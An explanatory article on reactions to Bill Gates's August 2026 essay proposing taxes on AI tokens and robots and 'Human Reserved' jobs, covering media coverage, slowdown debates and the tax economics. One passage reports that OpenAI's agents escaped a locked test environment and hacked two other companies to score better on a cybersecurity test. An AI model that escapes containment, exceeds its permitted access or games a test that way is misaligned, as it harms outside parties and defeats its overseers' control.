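# Responses to Bill Gates's August 2026 essay on taxing AI and reserving jobs for people

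## What did Gates propose in August 2026?

Bill Gates co-founded and led Microsoft, and now chairs the Gates Foundation, a charity that works mainly on disease and poverty. On 26 August 2026, he published an essay about artificial intelligence (AI) on his website, Gates Notes, under the headline "The turbulent AI era is here. The choices we make now are critical." The web page also has a shorter title, so the essay may be cited as Gates (2026), *The choices we make about AI now are critical*. The Wall Street Journal counted 5,784 words, according to a headline in a list of coverage compiled by the technology news site GeekWire. Most outlets rounded this to "nearly 6,000".

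Gates believes that within about ten years AI will do much of the thinking that employers now pay people for, and that no government is ready for it. He asked governments to build new institutions to manage the change, keep some work for people even when machines could do it, and tax AI and robots. The last two proposals set off an argument among economists, executives and columnists in several countries.

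### Why Gates thinks the old pattern will not repeat

Gates thinks the history of automation is a bad guide to how AI will affect jobs. He accepts that after tractors and factories put farm labourers out of work, their children and grandchildren found office jobs and people ended up richer. Those machines replaced particular kinds of labour, but human thinking stayed scarce, so displaced workers (or at least their descendants) could move into jobs that needed it. Redmond Channel Partner's *Bill Gates' Take on Jobs and AI* (2026), an article in a trade magazine for companies that sell Microsoft products, quotes his central claim that "AI for the first time can replace and even exceed human cognition." If he is right, displaced workers have no obvious jobs to move into. He predicts that without intervention there will be "far fewer" new jobs than there are jobs today, according to Axios' *Bill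 Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*.

The speed of the change makes this worse. The move from farms to factories to offices took generations, but Gates expects AI to disrupt law, customer service, medicine, software and manufacturing within a decade. Even the personal computer took about 20 years to change how people worked, a comparison from the essay that Hutchinson (2026) repeats in *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription* for ABC News. People had to buy a computer and learn to use it, whereas AI runs on devices they already own and takes instructions in ordinary language.

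In *Guest essay*, an abridged reprint on Stu Bykofsky's website, Gates acknowledges that until recently AI systems could not solve a simple Sudoku or count the letter R in "strawberry". They still make silly mistakes, but he thinks researchers are fixing this quickly by building models that check their own work. In his view, the important change will come when AI is reliable enough to work without supervision, because employers can then save money by removing the person altogether.

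When one company automates and uses the savings to cut its prices, its competitors have to automate too or lose customers. Gates calls this "a vicious cycle," as quoted in *Bill Gates calls for human-reserved jobs as AI reshapes work*, from HRD, a magazine for personnel managers. An employer who keeps staff out of kindness, despite the higher costs, may go out of business. Appeals to conscience therefore won't achieve much, so Gates turns to governments.

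Gates describes AI's effect on office work so far as modest. After generative AI spread, employment fell among young workers in the most exposed jobs but not among their older colleagues. He recalls that American unemployment reached roughly 25 percent in 1933 and accepts that AI may never push it that high. But he worries that, unlike the job losses of the 1930s, losses from AI would not reverse when the economy picked up. He makes a partial exception for software engineering, where lower costs should create new demand and offset some of the losses. His case rests mainly on a forecast of what AI will be able to do, and some early employment figures fit that forecast.

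### Three risks and a missing plan

Job loss is the first of three dangers in the essay. Gates expects early losses in sales, customer support, software engineering and paralegal work, followed by losses in tasks such as assessing loan applications and deciding which patients need care most urgently. He expects robots to start competing with people for some construction and hospitality work by the end of the decade. In his view, work gives people dignity and company as well as a wage, and he cites research linking factory closures to opioid deaths in parts of the United States.

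The other two dangers have less to do with employment. The first is that AI will help people do harm. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*, an article for Fortune, lists fraud, deepfakes, surveillance and the design of new diseases among Gates's examples. Gates also warns that even criminals with few skills will be able to attack companies and governments. The second danger is to children. Gates was an awkward boy who learned to get on with people through hard work and his mother's help, and he doubts he would have bothered if he'd had an AI companion that never got cross with him.

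Gates still expects AI to do a lot of good, such as helping doctors in small hospitals diagnose emergencies and giving poor farmers better advice on seeds, soil and weather than the richest farmers get today. These hopes shape his proposals, which aim to protect jobs without delaying cheap medicine.

Gates writes that "there is no plan to ease the entry into the AI era." He wants each country to set up a body that can coordinate policy on employment, security, education, tax and health, which separate departments now handle. GeekWire reports that he also wants an international organisation that borrows from nuclear weapons inspections, aviation rules and the treaties that protect the ozone layer. He does not think AI companies should lead this work. Gizmodo quotes his preference for "a public democratic process", with health workers, teachers and community leaders taking part alongside officials.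 Gates says he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI worldwide, but he does not expect to see one.

### A tax on AI tokens and robots

A token is the small unit of text or other data that an AI model processes. In English, it is often a short word or part of a longer one. AI companies count tokens to measure use and bill customers, much as a power company counts kilowatt-hours, so a token tax would be a tax on using AI. A robot tax would fall on machines that do work people would otherwise be paid to do.

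Gates argues that the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines." He bases this on two rules. The first is payroll tax, which employers pay on wages and which in the United States funds Social Security (mostly pensions) and Medicare (health insurance for older people). An American employer who pays someone $60,000 a year owes about $4,600 in payroll tax on top, and the worker pays the same again out of the wage. An employer who spends $60,000 on a robot owes no payroll tax. The second rule, called expensing, usually lets the employer deduct the robot's whole price from taxable profit in the year of purchase, instead of spreading the deduction over the robot's working life. Employers deduct wages as well, so payroll tax accounts for most of the difference in this example.

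Gates wants the new tax to "slow the rush away from human labor a little". Governments would spend the revenue on teaching displaced workers new skills and on more generous support for people who need it. Pringle (2026) explains in the Fortune article *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* that the money matters to him because governments collect less income tax when fewer people work, just as more people need help. He wants the help to reach workers who lose their jobs, workers whose hours or wages fall, and places where the losses are concentrated.

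The words "a little" matter because the tax's two purposes conflict. A tax heavy enough to stop companies automating would leave little automation to tax, but a mild one can slow automation somewhat and still raise some revenue. Gates also wants the tax to spare "purely beneficial" uses, giving cheaper medicine and education as examples. Neither he nor Pringle, in the passages she quotes, names a rate or explains how a tax office would tell a beneficial token from a harmful one.

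When Gates first suggested a robot tax in 2017, economists told him that taxing useful machines makes a country poorer. He now concedes that the tax is not the most efficient policy, but replies that his critics leave out the value of work to people and to society. He thinks so much innovation is coming that rich economies can afford "a little inefficiency as the price for keeping people employed". This is a value judgement, and it only works if the growth he expects arrives.

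Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, also proposed a token tax that month, in a bill. The New York Times newsletter DealBook noted this in an interview that TaxProf Blog excerpted.

### Work that stays human

"Human Reserved" is Gates's name for jobs or tasks that a society keeps for people even when machines could do them. He takes the phrase from nature reserves. A country could build roads and houses on protected land, he writes, but "we choose not to because the loss would be too great".

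Companies that use AI often promise to keep a "human in the loop", someone who checks the machine's work because it still makes mistakes. Redmond Channel Partner points out that this reason for employing people weakens as the technology improves. Gates wants a reason that would hold even if the machine made no mistakes.

Gates gives two reasons for reserving some jobs for people. The first is economic. Automating a role may put out of work a large number of people who cannot easily do anything else. Gates writes that you can't tell a 55-year-old who has spent a whole career in construction to work in an elder care home and expect them to find it fulfilling. The second reason concerns the work itself. His father died of Alzheimer's disease in 2020 after round-the-clock care from professionals who could tell what he needed when he could no longer explain it, and Gates calls their care "irreplaceably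 human". He also asks readers to imagine hearing from a robot that they have an incurable disease, and writes that there is no technical reason a robot couldn't tell them, but that it shouldn't.

These reasons may apply to different jobs and for different lengths of time. The case for protecting construction workers weakens once that generation retires, but the case for protecting carers remains. Gates allows for this by suggesting that countries reserve some jobs now, let AI into them over years or decades, and commit to keeping some for people. In education and mental health care, he expects a mixture, with a person in charge who uses AI to do more. Aberdeen and Grampian Chamber of Commerce highlighted this point for its members in Scotland.

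Gates also doesn't expect every country to reserve the same jobs for people. Some may insist that people look after the elderly, while Japan, which is short of young workers, may welcome robots in that role. The National (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, quotes this passage and also his description of Human Reserved as "an example of the kinds of ideas we'll need to consider", which many other reports left out. He is firmer about the tax, where he writes "I believe we should". He leaves open who would choose the reserved jobs, by what criteria, and how anyone would stop companies from quietly using robots in them. He writes that the answers "will need to be worked out in public".

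### What he wrote and what he told reporters

Gates arranged press coverage before the essay came out. He let Fortune read it in advance, and Pringle's first article went up at 3:02 a.m. New York time on the day of publication. He had given the New York Times an hour-long interview the week before. The newspaper ran it on the same day as the essay, and it also appeared as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026). Axios interviewed him at his office near Seattle and published several articles, including *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026). GeekWire also interviewed him, and the Wall Street Journal and MIT Technology Review covered the essay on the first day.

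A week before Gates published his essay, the Pew Research Center released a survey in which 71 percent of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, up from 64 percent in 2024, as Pringle notes. Only 5 percent expected more jobs.

Much of the confusion about Gates's proposals began with his interviews. He was blunter in them than in the essay, and he tried out numbers and examples that the essay did not include. Many reporters then presented his interview remarks and the essay together.

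| Subject | In the essay | Only in interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Where AI is heading | It could be a great equalizer or a terrible source of injustice, and the transition will be turbulent even if it goes well | He told Axios that the present course carries "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" |
| Examples of reserved work | Telling a patient about an incurable disease; care like his father's; jobs of workers who cannot easily change career | He suggested childcare and jury service to Axios |
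| Share of jobs reserved | No figure | He told Axios that 40 percent, at first, was as high as he could get; he told GeekWire that he had worked on the figure with the chatbot Claude |
| Size of the tax change | A tax that slows the move away from human labour "a little" | He told Axios that he meant a bigger change to the tax system than any in his lifetime |
| New diseases | AI will make them easier to design | He told GeekWire that governments should require monitoring of any AI model able to design new molecules |
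| AI companies | They should not lead the search for solutions | He told the New York Times, in the interview that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted, that people in the industry are "very worried" in private |

As the row on tax shows, Gates's proposal sounds like a modest levy in his essay but like the largest tax reform since the 1950s in his comments in Axios. The two descriptions may be compatible, since a small effect on hiring could still require a large change in what governments tax, but he doesn't explain how they fit together.

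The Next Web's *Bill Gates proposes ‘Human Reserved’ jobs and a tax on AI tokens* is typical of coverage that mixes Gates's essay with his Axios interview. It presents the 40 percent ceiling and the example of jury service as parts of his proposal without mentioning that they come from the interview. It also treats 40 percent as a limit Gates has set, although he described it as the most he could reach "in a very extreme form" of the idea.

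Coverage by Canada's CTV News could also mislead because it joined two separate passages of the essay. It quoted Gates's complaint that there is no plan for entering the AI era, then added that he would probably support one but did not think it would happen. In the essay, those last remarks are about a plan to slow AI down worldwide. Gates thinks governments can still prepare, and he spends much of the essay telling them how.

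## Did Gates call for AI to be slowed down?

On the day Gates published his essay, the right-wing American news site Breitbart covered it under the headline "Tech Evangelist Bill Gates Suddenly Argues AI Needs to Slow Down to Protect Humanity". The reporter, Lucas Nolan, called Gates a "leftist" and presented taxes on AI as a progressive cause. Gates did say he would like AI systems to improve more slowly, but he doesn't think anyone can make that happen, and most of his requests to governments are for other things.

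Gates expressed this wish in a Washington Post interview that appeared on the same day as the essay. International Business Times' *Bill Gates Wants AI to Slow Down* (2026) draws on the interview and reports that, for the first time in his life, Gates wishes a new technology would slow down. "I'm surprised to feel this way," he told the Post. He said that over the past year AI had progressed faster than he expected, especially in writing software and in cybersecurity, where he called some of its new abilities "mind-blowing". Breitbart's account therefore has some basis in the interview, but wishing that AI would slow down is a weaker position than arguing that it "needs" to.

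### What the essay says about speed

Gates writes that he has always wanted innovation to go faster, but that with AI "my feelings are more complicated." In the abridged reprint, *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, he explains that he would like the world to get the benefits quickly and the problems as late as possible, but they are arriving together. He told Axios that "the good stuff is moving a bit slowly" while the bad stuff, apart from robots, is "imminent". His complaint that the benefits are slow suggests that he does not simply want AI to slow down.

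Gates wants time to prepare. He writes that the people who need it most have the least of it, such as an accounting worker whose employer brings in a bot, or someone on $20 an hour who loses their job to a robot that costs $10 an hour. Governments could give these people more time by trying to hold the technology back or by preparing sooner. Gates puts nearly all his effort into preparing sooner.

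In his best-known remark on slowing AI, Gates writes that if someone had "a credible plan for slowing down AI advances globally," he "would likely support it." But he doesn't think this will happen, because the "geopolitical and economic incentives" to go at full speed are too strong (quoted in full in Isidore, *Bill Gates proposes major limits on AI development*, CNN).

Gates's endorsement is heavily qualified. He would only "likely" support a plan to slow AI down, and it would have to be credible and cover the whole world, so he is not asking one company or country to slow down alone. He told GeekWire that most people he talks to in the industry say they might slow down if everybody else did. He describes much the same problem for employers, who have to automate once their competitors do. He thinks governments can do something about the employers' problem, since a government can tax every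 employer in its territory. But no government can give orders to AI companies in a rival country.

Not everyone accepts that slowing AI has to wait for a global plan. The AI ethicist Joanna Bryson responded to the essay the next day in a list of quick notes, *Gates joke here, maybe "Bryson at the Gates of Dawning AI"* (2026). In response to the passage on slowing AI, she asked why governments don't charge companies "a fortune" if they fail to make their products governable, maintainable and safe to use. A single country could do this, because it can fine any company that sells there, including foreign ones. Companies would probably then take longer over each product. But fines would not prevent a foreign laboratory from building stronger models for its own government, which is the kind of competition Gates thinks nobody can stop.

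### Three meanings of "slow"

Much of the disagreement about what Gates wants comes from using one word for several policies.

| Policy | What would change | Gates's position |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing development | AI systems themselves would improve more slowly | He would like it but does not expect it |
| Slowing adoption | Employers would replace workers with existing AI more slowly | He proposes it in the essay |
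| Restricting dangerous uses | Governments would control what people can do with the most capable AI, however fast it improves | He proposes it, in most detail in interviews |

Governments could adopt any of these without the others. If every AI company stopped training new models tomorrow, employers would still have years of work left putting today's models to use, and people would keep losing jobs. Researchers could also keep building better robots elsewhere if one country taxed every robot within its borders.

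The token tax and the Human Reserved jobs are both meant to slow the adoption of AI. Gates wants the tax to slow the move away from human labour "a little", and he suggests letting AI into some reserved jobs "slowly over years or decades". Economists discussed whether a tax would have that effect. Neither proposal would require AI companies to stop improving their models. A heavy enough tax might stop them indirectly, by cutting their sales and therefore their research funding. But Gates doesn't make this argument, and it would be hard to reconcile with his wish to keep cheap medicine and education coming. Good Morning America, which carried the ABC News report by Hutchinson, missed the distinction between adopting AI and developing it, and described the token tax as a way to slow the technology's advance.

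Gates is much more insistent about dangerous uses. His main example is AI that can design new molecules, because a few people could use it to create a disease. The compulsory monitoring he suggested to GeekWire would cover both free and commercial models, and governments would have to write the rule so that nobody could copy a model elsewhere and remove the monitoring. In his New York Times interview, he called for international agreements with clear criteria for monitoring and restricting extreme risks, and offered to debate anyone who opposed mandatory reviews.

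Under an executive order that President Trump signed in June, the US government asked AI companies to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release, but the order ruled out making this a licensing requirement. Gates asked GeekWire what threshold the testers were looking for and what they would do if a model crossed it. "The whole thing seems so empty to me," he said. A month later, according to Constantin (2026) in *'The most dangerous thing'*, Gates told the journalist Ezra Klein that AI had crossed danger thresholds in biology and cybersecurity early in the year, and that leaving the industry to regulate itself was "insane".

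Restricting dangerous uses of AI can also slow its development. If a regulator could hold back a model that failed its review, the company would have to fix the model before selling it, and its next one might come later too. Gates complains that the American scheme has no consequences, so he presumably wants some. But the only measure he specifies in the GeekWire interview is monitoring, which could leave a company free to build its next model as fast as it liked. His rules might delay particular models without being a plan to slow the whole field.

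### How other outlets put it

CNN's headline, "Bill Gates proposes major limits on AI development", goes further than Breitbart's in one respect, because it describes Gates as proposing a slowdown, or something close to one, while Breitbart's described him as arguing for one. But the two specific proposals Isidore takes from the essay, the tax and the reserved jobs, limit how employers use AI. The report's only passage about slowing development is Gates's statement that it won't happen.

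Gates's interview with the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper gives Isidore some support for the headline. Gates told Cooper he was "kind of shocked" that the criteria for reviewing AI models and the actions to reduce their harms were "completely missing". Compulsory reviews would be a limit on developers, perhaps a major one, so a headline about limits on dangerous AI would have been fair.

The technology discussion site Slashdot copied CNN's headline for its post *Bill Gates Proposes Major Limits On AI Development*, and some readers assumed it accurately described Gates's proposal. One commenter said it was "dumb to try to stifle it when it's just developing". Another liked the idea of boundaries but feared that greed would defeat them. Gates had written roughly the same about a global slowdown. A third complained that the headline had very little to do with the essay. The complaint was reasonable,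 but the commenter had asked a chatbot to summarise the essay and concluded that Gates mainly talks about healthcare in Africa.

Other outlets avoided the problem by leading with jobs. *Bill Gates outlines the stakes of the AI era* (Revell, 2026), a Fox Business report, has a headline about what AI could do to society and a summary about reserving roles for people to ease the transition. Fox Business and Breitbart both have largely conservative audiences, so politics alone can't explain why Breitbart led with the slowdown. The National also led with Human Reserved jobs. It described the tax as a way to slow "the speed at which firms are replacing humans with machines", which matches Gates's proposal to slow adoption.

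Gizmodo's *Bill Gates Warns Humanity About AI* quotes Gates in the rest of its headline as saying "We do not have the luxury of moving slowly". By "we", Gates means governments and the others who must plan for the transition, and he wants them to set up new institutions before a crisis forces them to. The quotation therefore doesn't contradict Breitbart, though it seems to at first. It is consistent to want AI to slow down and politicians to speed up, and quick political action becomes more urgent if AI can't be slowed down.

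Stu Bykofsky chose the headline "High tech leader demands restraints on AI" for the abridged reprint on his website. "Restraints" could cover a tax, reserved jobs and safety rules, so the headline is hard to call wrong. But the reprint omits the passage about a credible plan, so its readers see neither Gates's likely support for a global slowdown nor his doubt that one will happen.

ZeroHedge, a financial news site with a strong distrust of governments and experts, quoted Gates as writing "Most jobs will disappear forever." The line is "Many jobs will disappear forever" in the reprint and in the quotations by Fortune (2026) and HRD. Unless Gates changed the word after publication, ZeroHedge misquoted him.

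The misquoted "most" would mean that more than half of all jobs vanish for good. Gates expects heavy losses but accepts that unemployment may not reach Depression levels, which would be hard to believe if most jobs were about to disappear and few new ones replaced them. The misquotation also makes a slowdown look like the only sane response. If "many" jobs disappear, the retraining and stronger safety net that Gates wants the tax to pay for could be reasonable responses too.

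### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The demand in Breitbart's headline was similar to one that had made news four weeks earlier. On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short open letter to the American government. Its signers included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines. An early version of the page listed 1,171 names. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, counted 1,224 the day after publication and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter.

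The signers worry that AI companies may be close to automating their own research. If AI systems built better AI systems, progress could become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. The signers write that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the world has no tools for slowing everyone down together. They ask the government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They don't explain what these tools would be, but an obvious candidate is a way for one country to check that another has slowed down.

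In the letter, the signers request the option of slowing AI down and leave open when anyone should use it. Beatrice Nolan (2026) made this clear in Fortune's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, writing that the tools were for slowing AI "if it ever becomes necessary". The CNN wire report, which ABC7 published as *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), did not make this clear and opened with the employees urging the government to slow the pace of AI development. CNN and Breitbart made the same leap in reporting on Gates a month later.

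Earlier events had made it easy to read a letter with "pacing" in its title as a call to slow AI down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score better on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause training its own models. He later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt.

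The statement came from employees of AI companies, so Gates is not a signer, and he doesn't mention it in his interviews as reported by GeekWire, Axios and the New York Times. This doesn't show whether he supports or opposes it. He and the signers agree about why companies won't slow down alone. But the signers treat the lack of a credible plan as a problem that engineers and diplomats could work on, while Gates treats it as a reason not to expect a slowdown.

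This pessimism is a little odd given his own proposals. He wants an international body that borrows from nuclear inspections, and he wants the countries with the leading AI developers to start meeting now, before competition makes cooperation harder. If inspectors could check that every laboratory monitors its molecule-designing models, they might also be able to check how fast those laboratories are training new models. The best reply on Gates's behalf is that a government gives up little by making it harder for terrorists to design a disease, but may give up a military or economic lead by slowing its AI companies. That would explain why he pushes for an agreement on monitoring but despairs of one on slowing down, though he doesn't make this comparison himself.

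### How far Breitbart was right

Breitbart was right about what Gates would prefer, and the GeekWire interview supports its reading more than the essay does. Gates recalled that people in AI used to say the industry would stop and think hard before going on if it reached certain dangers, such as making bioweapons easier to build or losing control of the technology. "We're in the process of crossing every single one of those thresholds," he said. It's fair to infer that he wishes the industry had stopped.

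The headline is wrong to say that Gates "argues AI needs to slow down". He starts from the expectation that it will not, and in his subtitle he asks for "a plan to ensure that the good outweighs the bad". He urges leaders to act soon by warning that without solutions "some groups will push for stopping AI development and deployment altogether", which someone campaigning for a halt would be unlikely to present as a warning. The word "suddenly" is partly right, because Gates had rejected a pause in 2023 and his wish for slower progress was new, but he had been suggesting a robot tax since 2017.

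The political labels don't help much either. Greg Casar's bill shows that some Democrats favour a token tax, but the New York Times reported that the idea had also gained some support on Wall Street. Gates told Axios that neither American party was "very knowledgeable or being thoughtful about this". Breitbart put the tax under a headline about slowing AI down, which invited readers to judge it as a way to hold back technology. Gates proposes it as a way to make employers a little slower to replace people, and someone who thinks, as he does, that a global slowdown is hopeless could still support it.

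## Would a tax on AI tokens and robots fix the tax system or penalise productivity?

Gates begins his case for the tax by claiming that the American tax system "nudges" employers towards machines. If it does, a tax on robots and AI could correct a distortion that Congress created; otherwise, it would charge companies extra for using better tools. The nudge is real, although Gates partly misdescribes it, and his proposed tax would be a clumsy way to remove it.

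### A $50,000 worker and a $50,000 robot

Employers can deduct wages as well as the cost of robots, so their tax treatment differs less than Gates suggests. Suppose a profitable American company can spend $50,000 on a year's wages or $50,000 on a robot. The table uses the federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent and ignores state taxes, workers' benefits and the cost of running the robot.

| | $50,000 in wages | $50,000 robot |
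|---|---|---|
| Employer's payroll tax (7.65 percent) | $3,825 | None |
| Cost before corporate tax | $53,825 | $50,000 |
| Corporate tax saved by deducting that cost | $11,303 | $10,500 |
| Cost after tax | $42,522 | $39,500 |

The company pays about $3,000 more for the worker after tax, entirely because of payroll tax. The worker pays another $3,825 out of the wage, so the government collects $7,650 in total. The gap grows over time, because a company with a robot that lasts five years avoids five years of payroll tax.

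Expensing gives the robot no advantage over the wage, but it makes robots cheaper than they would otherwise be. If the company had to spread its deduction evenly over five years, it would still save $10,500 in tax, but the delay would cost it about $780 at an interest rate of 4 percent.

Congress keeps changing this rule. A 2017 law let companies deduct the full price of most equipment at once from 2018 to 2022. The allowance then shrank each year until a 2025 law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, restored it. In *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, an article for the Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank, Muresianu points out that companies can now deduct short-lived equipment immediately, as they do wages, but must still spread their deductions for most long-lived assets. Muresianu concludes that the tax code "does not advantage automation". This is right about deductions, so that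 half of Gates's argument fails. But Muresianu's comparison leaves out payroll tax, and Gates's argument about that tax is sound.

Workers who pay payroll tax earn a pension and medical cover in old age, which robots will never receive. This weakens the argument that fairness requires the same tax on robots, but it makes no difference to an employer deciding whether a worker or a robot is cheaper.

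### How heavily does the United States tax work and equipment?

Work and equipment are subject to other taxes besides payroll tax and corporate tax. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) tried to account for them all by calculating effective tax rates, the share that all the relevant taxes together take from what an employer pays for work or from what an investment in equipment earns.

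The estimated tax rate on labour is 25.5 percent, mostly from payroll tax at 15.3 percent and income tax at about 10 percent. Including the welfare payments people lose when they take a job raises it to 33.5 percent. The estimated rate on equipment and software was about 20 percent in 2000, 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 law. More generous write-offs explain roughly half of the fall from 20 to 10 percent. The 5 percent estimate is probably still about right, because the 2025 law restored the full expensing it was based on.

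The rate on equipment is so low because expensing lets a company deduct the whole price at once. The government in effect covers 21 percent of the cost and later takes 21 percent of the earnings, and for an investment that only just pays for itself, the two cancel out. If the company borrowed the money, it can usually deduct the interest as well, which can turn the tax into a subsidy.

In *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth*, published in the Washington Post a month before Gates's essay, Michel (2026) rejects the idea that governments tax capital lightly. Michel directs tax policy studies at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He writes that labour and capital both face top federal rates of about 40 percent, counting shareholders' taxes as well as corporate tax. He attributes the apparent gap to the timing of deductions, and calls expensing "equal treatment, not a handout".

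Both sides' figures can be right because they measure different things. Michel's top rates apply to the profits of a very successful investment. Acemoglu and his co-authors also count shareholders' taxes, but they estimate the tax on an ordinary new investment after deductions, and they allow for the many shareholders, such as pension funds, that pay no tax on their gains. An employer deciding whether to buy one more robot faces a rate closer to theirs. So Gates has decent evidence for a gap between taxes on work and taxes on robots, though most of the gap comes from heavy taxes on work and less from the robot write-off he stresses.

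The two camps also disagree about whether income has shifted from labour to capital. Acemoglu and colleagues report that labour's share of income in private business outside farming fell from 63 percent in 1980 to 56 percent in 2017. Michel says that the share, "measured properly", has stayed around 70 percent for almost a century. Muresianu uses a similar figure and explains that it leaves out depreciation, the income companies need to replace worn-out equipment. Companies now own more computers and software, which need replacing often, so the choice of measure matters a lot. It matters less for Gates's argument, which is about what AI will do to wages.

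### What critics said in 2017

The argument started in February 2017, when Gates spoke to Delaney, the editor of the news site Quartz, for *Bill Gates: This is why we should tax robots*. Gates said that a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work pays income tax and Social Security tax on it, so if a robot takes over, "you'd think that we'd tax the robot at a similar level". He was willing to slow automation "somewhat" to give hard-hit places time to adjust.

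Gates was more hopeful then about where displaced workers would go. He wanted the tax to pay for people to look after the elderly, teach smaller classes and help children with special needs, and he thought a country that managed this would be better off overall. In 2026 he still wants to pay for retraining, but he now expects far fewer jobs for people to retrain for, so the tax must also keep some people in the jobs they have.

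The European Parliament had just considered a tax on robot owners to pay for retraining, and on 16 February 2017 it adopted rules for robotics without the tax. Stan (2026), in *How Bill Gates uses AI, and why he thinks nobody is preparing*, gives the vote as 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, and writes that Europe "answered that question" in the month Gates raised it. This is a little unfair to Gates. Delaney's article already mentions the decision, so the members weren't responding to the interview. They were also voting on a whole set of rules, so the count doesn't show how many of the 396 opposed the tax.

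The economist Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, responded to Gates directly. He called Gates "seriously astray" and said the tax risked being "protectionism against progress", as Pringle recalls in Fortune. A tariff protects a country's producers from cheaper foreign goods but raises prices for its consumers. Summers thought a robot tax would do much the same for workers threatened by cheaper production.

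Robert Seamans, a professor at New York University's business school, was more cautious. He agreed that automation would force governments to rethink taxes, but said that "based on the data we currently have" a robot tax would be bad policy, because companies would buy fewer robots and the economy would grow more slowly. Where robots help workers produce more, the tax would also lead companies to hire fewer people and raise wages less. His objection depends on how often robots help workers rather than replace them, which could change with the technology.

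Research on ordinary equipment mostly supports him. Eric Zwick, an economist who studies investment taxes, reviewed it in a comment published with the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues. When tax breaks led companies to buy more equipment, their total spending on wages rose, and local employment held steady or increased. But one study found that the companies employed more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones.

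The International Federation of Robotics, an industry group, has gone further, saying that Gates's tax would "solve a problem that does not exist", according to Manufacturing Dive, because automation raises productivity and so creates jobs. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that promotes technology, argues that automation lowers prices, people spend the savings on other things, and the companies that make those things hire more staff. This did happen with tractors and factories, but Gates accepts that and expects AI to be different, so the history does little to rebut him.

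### When does taxing a robot make sense?

Economists usually advise governments not to tax machines. In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that a government with good enough taxes on people has no reason to interfere with how companies produce things. It should let them use the cheapest method, then tax and share out the larger output. Acemoglu and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their own model, but only for a government that has already set its taxes on labour and capital correctly, which they think the American government hasn't done.

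Suppose a machine that costs $52,000 a year can do the job of a worker who earns $50,000. Payroll tax raises the cost of the worker to $53,825, so the employer saves $1,825 by switching to the machine. Without the tax, the worker would have been cheaper. The tax has led the employer to choose a more expensive way of doing the work, and if the worker can't find another job, the country also loses what they would have produced.

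Acemoglu and colleagues call this "so-so automation". Society loses very little by discouraging it, because the machine was barely worth using, and gains when the worker stays employed. They calculate that an automation tax of about 10 percent would raise employment by 1.14 percent if the rest of the tax system stayed the same. Companies would then automate a task only when doing so cut its cost by more than about 10 percent.

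*Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020), published by Brookings, finds that fixing the underlying taxes on labour and capital works better than taxing automation. Cutting the effective tax on labour from 25.5 to 18.2 percent and raising the tax on capital from 10 to 26.7 percent would increase employment by about 4 percent and remove the need for an automation tax. In an interview for Brookings, Acemoglu said the beauty of this approach is that it leaves decisions about automation to companies.

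This research partly supports Gates, but his proposal is different. Acemoglu and colleagues would tax only automation that is barely worth doing. They say this is not a robot tax, and in one version they combine it with a lower tax on capital, so that companies make full use of machines that are clearly better than people. A tax on every robot and every token would fall on useful machines as well as mediocre ones.

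It may be impossible to tax technology that replaces workers without also taxing technology that helps them. Lawrence Katz, another economist who commented on the paper, said that tax officials can sort equipment by type and expected lifespan, but can't easily tell which tasks it takes over. One program might help an accountant while another in the same category replaces one. If the tax rates differed, companies would relabel their equipment to get the lower rate. Katz preferred to subsidise the wages or training of workers at risk.

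He also warned about foreign competition. A French study found that automation increased employment in industries that compete internationally, presumably because factories that didn't automate lost business to factories abroad. A tax that protects cashiers' jobs might therefore cause car workers to lose theirs.

Zwick questioned the estimates. The best tax rate on anything depends partly on how much of it disappears when you tax it. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that when savers keep 1 percent more of their returns, they supply 0.65 percent more capital, which makes capital slightly less responsive than labour. Zwick thinks most economists would expect capital to be more responsive, and he cites earlier estimates between 6 and 14 percent. If those are closer to the truth, the ideal tax on capital is lower and the American system is less biased than Acemoglu and colleagues suggest. The Tax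 Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* adds that a cashier replaced by a self-checkout machine can do other useful work, which is a fair point if there are other jobs to do.

The theory supports Gates's reply that rich economies can afford "a little inefficiency" to keep people employed, as long as the inefficiency is small. Economists' rule of thumb is that doubling a tax's rate roughly quadruples the waste it causes. A mild tax that stops only so-so automation could cause almost no waste, or even do some good. But Gates can't assume that the far larger reform he described to Axios would also cause little waste.

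He is more convincing when he complains that critics ignore the value of work beyond the wage. Acemoglu and colleagues mention that joblessness harms families and communities, but they leave these harms out of their calculations because they are hard to measure. Including them would strengthen the case for keeping people employed, though not necessarily for doing so with a robot tax.

### Why tokens are hard to tax

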